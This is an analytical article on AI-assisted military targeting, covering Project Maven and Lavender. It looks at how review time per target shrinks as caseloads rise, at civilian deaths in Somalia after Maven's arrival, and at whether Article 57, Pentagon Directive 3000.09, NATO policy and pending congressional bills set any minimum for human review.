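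Whether software gives reviewers more time to think depends on how many extra targets the commander demands. By Drew Cukor's rough estimate, a target that took 100 minutes of staff time got three minutes of analysis. Suppose software now does all the gathering and the same staff handle ten times as many targets, the increase that CSIS reported for Iran. Each target then gets ten minutes of analysis, more than three times as much as before. But if 20 people do the work of 2,000, as in the army exercises, each target gets one minute, a third of the original time. Once targets per person rise more than about 33-fold, reviewers have less time for judgement than before, even if all the clerical work is automated, though the exact figure means little.

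### Did civilian harm fall in Somalia?

Supporters of AI targeting claim that it also makes strikes more accurate, which would protect civilians even if reviews were shorter. A Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) looked for such an effect in Somalia. According to Katrina Manson's history of the project, Maven's image-recognition software arrived at an airbase there in December 2017. Shabibi used Airwars' records of alleged American strikes to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. A news site's summary, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), gives the counts of strikes and deaths, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

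| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The change from one strike in seven to one in five involves so few strikes that it could be due to chance.

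Looser rules for strikes could have raised the death toll even without the software. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those requirements and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The Pulitzer Center (2023) describes a strike under the looser rules in which an American task force mistook a woman and a child for an adult man.

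The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi could not compare strikes that used Maven with similar ones that did not. Airwars' figures also depend on reports from people on the ground, and reporting may have changed over the four years. The software of 2017 was also much cruder than today's. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), an article in the American law and policy journal Just Security, reports that in early tests human analysts correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time and Maven 60 per cent, with Maven's accuracy falling to 30 per cent in snow.

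The study therefore does not show that Maven caused more deaths. It is evidence against the idea that adding AI is enough to reduce deaths, although the toll might have risen further without Maven.

Shabibi also describes a case in which faster detection apparently led directly to harm. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, known as Barakat. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The U.S. military rejected the claim that they were civilians harmed by mistake. If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle and the error was in deciding who was inside, but nobody has published how long that decision took.

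### What does Article 57 require?

The most relevant law is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or minimise civilian harm. They may not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

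Britain and most other NATO members are parties to the treaty, but the United States and Israel are not. The Red Cross's study of customary law treats the duty to verify as binding on every state, and the Pentagon accepts a duty to take feasible precautions in its law-of-war manual.

Article 57 sets no minimum review time, and many governments take its word "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A lawyer defending a 20-second approval can therefore argue that compliance depends on everything the force did, and that the approval was only the last step. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm that nothing has changed at a naval base analysts have studied for months, and there may be no more time than that when a launcher is about to fire.

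The argument is much weaker when nothing is urgent. If a force could have spent 10 minutes checking whether a man belonged to an armed group but spent only 20 seconds, it has not done everything feasible unless it needed the remaining time for other work. Even then, its commanders chose how many names to put on the list and how many people to assign to checking them.

Andersin concludes that commanders must allow enough time and have enough staff to verify the targets that software generates, partly because a resemblance to known fighters, which Lavender reportedly looked for, does not settle a person's legal status. Whether a civilian has lost legal protection by taking part in the fighting depends on what that person is doing and intends. Andersin does not say how much time or how many staff would be enough.

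Andersin also cites an Israeli official who said in 2023, before the Gaza war, that preparing a target had once taken hours and "now takes minutes, with a few more minutes for human review". A few minutes is several times longer than the 20 seconds that "B." later described. Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan describe a "target room" where legal advisers, operational advisers and senior intelligence officers go over the targets. If every name from Lavender passed through such a room, B.'s check was only one part of the review. But another Israeli officer, who worked in a targeting operations room, said that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist".

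Lawyers disagree more deeply about proportionality, the comparison of civilian harm with military advantage. Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law, argues that the law calls for an objective assessment of facts and does not depend on value judgements that machines cannot make. If so, software could do much of the work in advance, and a short human check might be enough. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli legal scholar, argues in effect that lives and military advantage have no common unit. Andersin agrees, and adds that a fixed number of acceptable deaths cannot replace a judgement about the particular attack. On this view, the law requires somebody to take the time to weigh each case, and a review that relied on a table of permitted casualties would be faster only because it skipped that step.

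A minimum review time would give investigators a standard to compare with what happened. A force that routinely allows ten minutes in realistic exercises would struggle to argue that ten minutes was impossible in similar combat conditions. The minimum would not settle whether the force had complied with the law, since a reviewer can spend ten minutes on the wrong evidence.

### Policies on human judgement

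The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last rewrote in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it gives no number of minutes, cases or hours. The directive binds the Pentagon's staff, but the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress. According to ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), federal law does not clearly prohibit AI-enabled weapons from selecting and attacking a person without real human control.

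The directive is also mainly about weapons, whereas Maven recommends targets to people who then choose a weapon. The House version of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to AI that supports or influences decisions on the use of force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the defence analyst Bryan Clark calls the extension to mission planning a "big change".

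British and NATO policies are similarly general. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. NATO's 2021 principles call for appropriate judgement and care, and for clear human responsibility. Neither specifies a review time or a caseload. An officer approving 80 targets an hour could claim to satisfy all three policies, and a critic could cite no numerical limit to prove otherwise.

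Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and at its review conference in November 2026 they considered whether to begin negotiating a treaty. Any treaty would bind a country's armed forces only after governments had agreed on a text and that country had joined. Bot Mutiny reports, citing The Intercept, that the definition used in the talks covers only systems that both select and strike a target. Maven recommends targets but does not strike them, so a treaty with that definition would not regulate how long people review its recommendations.

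### Bills before Congress

Senators introduced several bills on military AI in May and June 2026. Just Security compared six and found that they generally rely on human judgement as the main safeguard but do not specify how much time, information and independence a person needs to exercise it. It also found that none addresses the consequences of the pace and scale of AI-enabled operations.

A strict rule on responsibility can still permit hurried review. Senator Adam Schiff's U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements and require that commander to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". The commander would be the highest-ranking officer with authority over the weapon. A general who personally examined 1,000 targets in a day would have 86 seconds for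 each, even without sleeping, so in practice the general would have to approve whole classes of target or rely on subordinates. The bill would also require records of the data behind each target and of what the operators did, which could show how long reviews took if the Pentagon recorded the times.

Two other bills come closer to addressing workload. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or unusual outputs for additional human review, though a convincing decoy may produce an output that is neither. A bill by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton would have the Pentagon study how AI affects its staff's performance and skills, and when it improves or worsens them. The bill sets no staffing level, but the study could measure how often reviewers catch errors at different caseloads.

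Parts of these proposals reached the Senate committee's version of the annual defence bill. That version would require commanders and operators to be able to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force, and to understand the setting in which a weapon operates. Staff would learn to question and override AI, and the Pentagon would keep a record of the system's failures. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The two chambers usually agree on a common text in December or January. A proposed House amendment called for a review of the risks from AI that recommends targets without meaningful human control (House Rules Committee, 2026).

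Only ARI's proposal gives a number. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, and would let commanders waive the rule if they notify Congress. It argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that extra time brings little improvement after about seven. Part of its evidence is a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars grasp the traffic around them, which is a much easier task than finding out whether a building has become a school.

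Five seconds is a quarter of the time that B. described in Gaza. ARI calls it a conservative minimum and says that training and better displays are also necessary. But the same paper describes human control as meaningless in engagements of ten seconds or less, twice its proposed minimum. The rule might prevent some fully automatic attacks, but it would be far too low a standard for reviewing planned targets, and commanders might use it as one.

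| Rule or proposal | Status | Minimum review time | Limit on cases or hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Binding on parties to the treaty; much of it also customary law | None | None |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy, binding on its staff | None | None |
| British policy and NATO principles | Policy | None | None |
| The six Senate bills | Drafts | None, according to Just Security's comparison | None that Just Security describes |
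| ARI's proposal | Advocacy, not a bill | 5 seconds, for autonomous attacks only | None |

### Questions for the Pentagon

Anna Mysyshyn and Joseph Chapa spoke at the September hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House of Representatives body that examines human rights but cannot pass legislation. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists three other witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. None of the five represented the Pentagon, so they could raise the concern about rushed reviews but were unlikely to provide the military's own figures.

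In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. To find out whether review is working, lawmakers would need to know how many people reviewed targets on the busiest day in Iran, the median time they spent on each target, the share they rejected and the results of any tests with planted errors. The Pentagon could give Congress these figures in a closed session without revealing any target.
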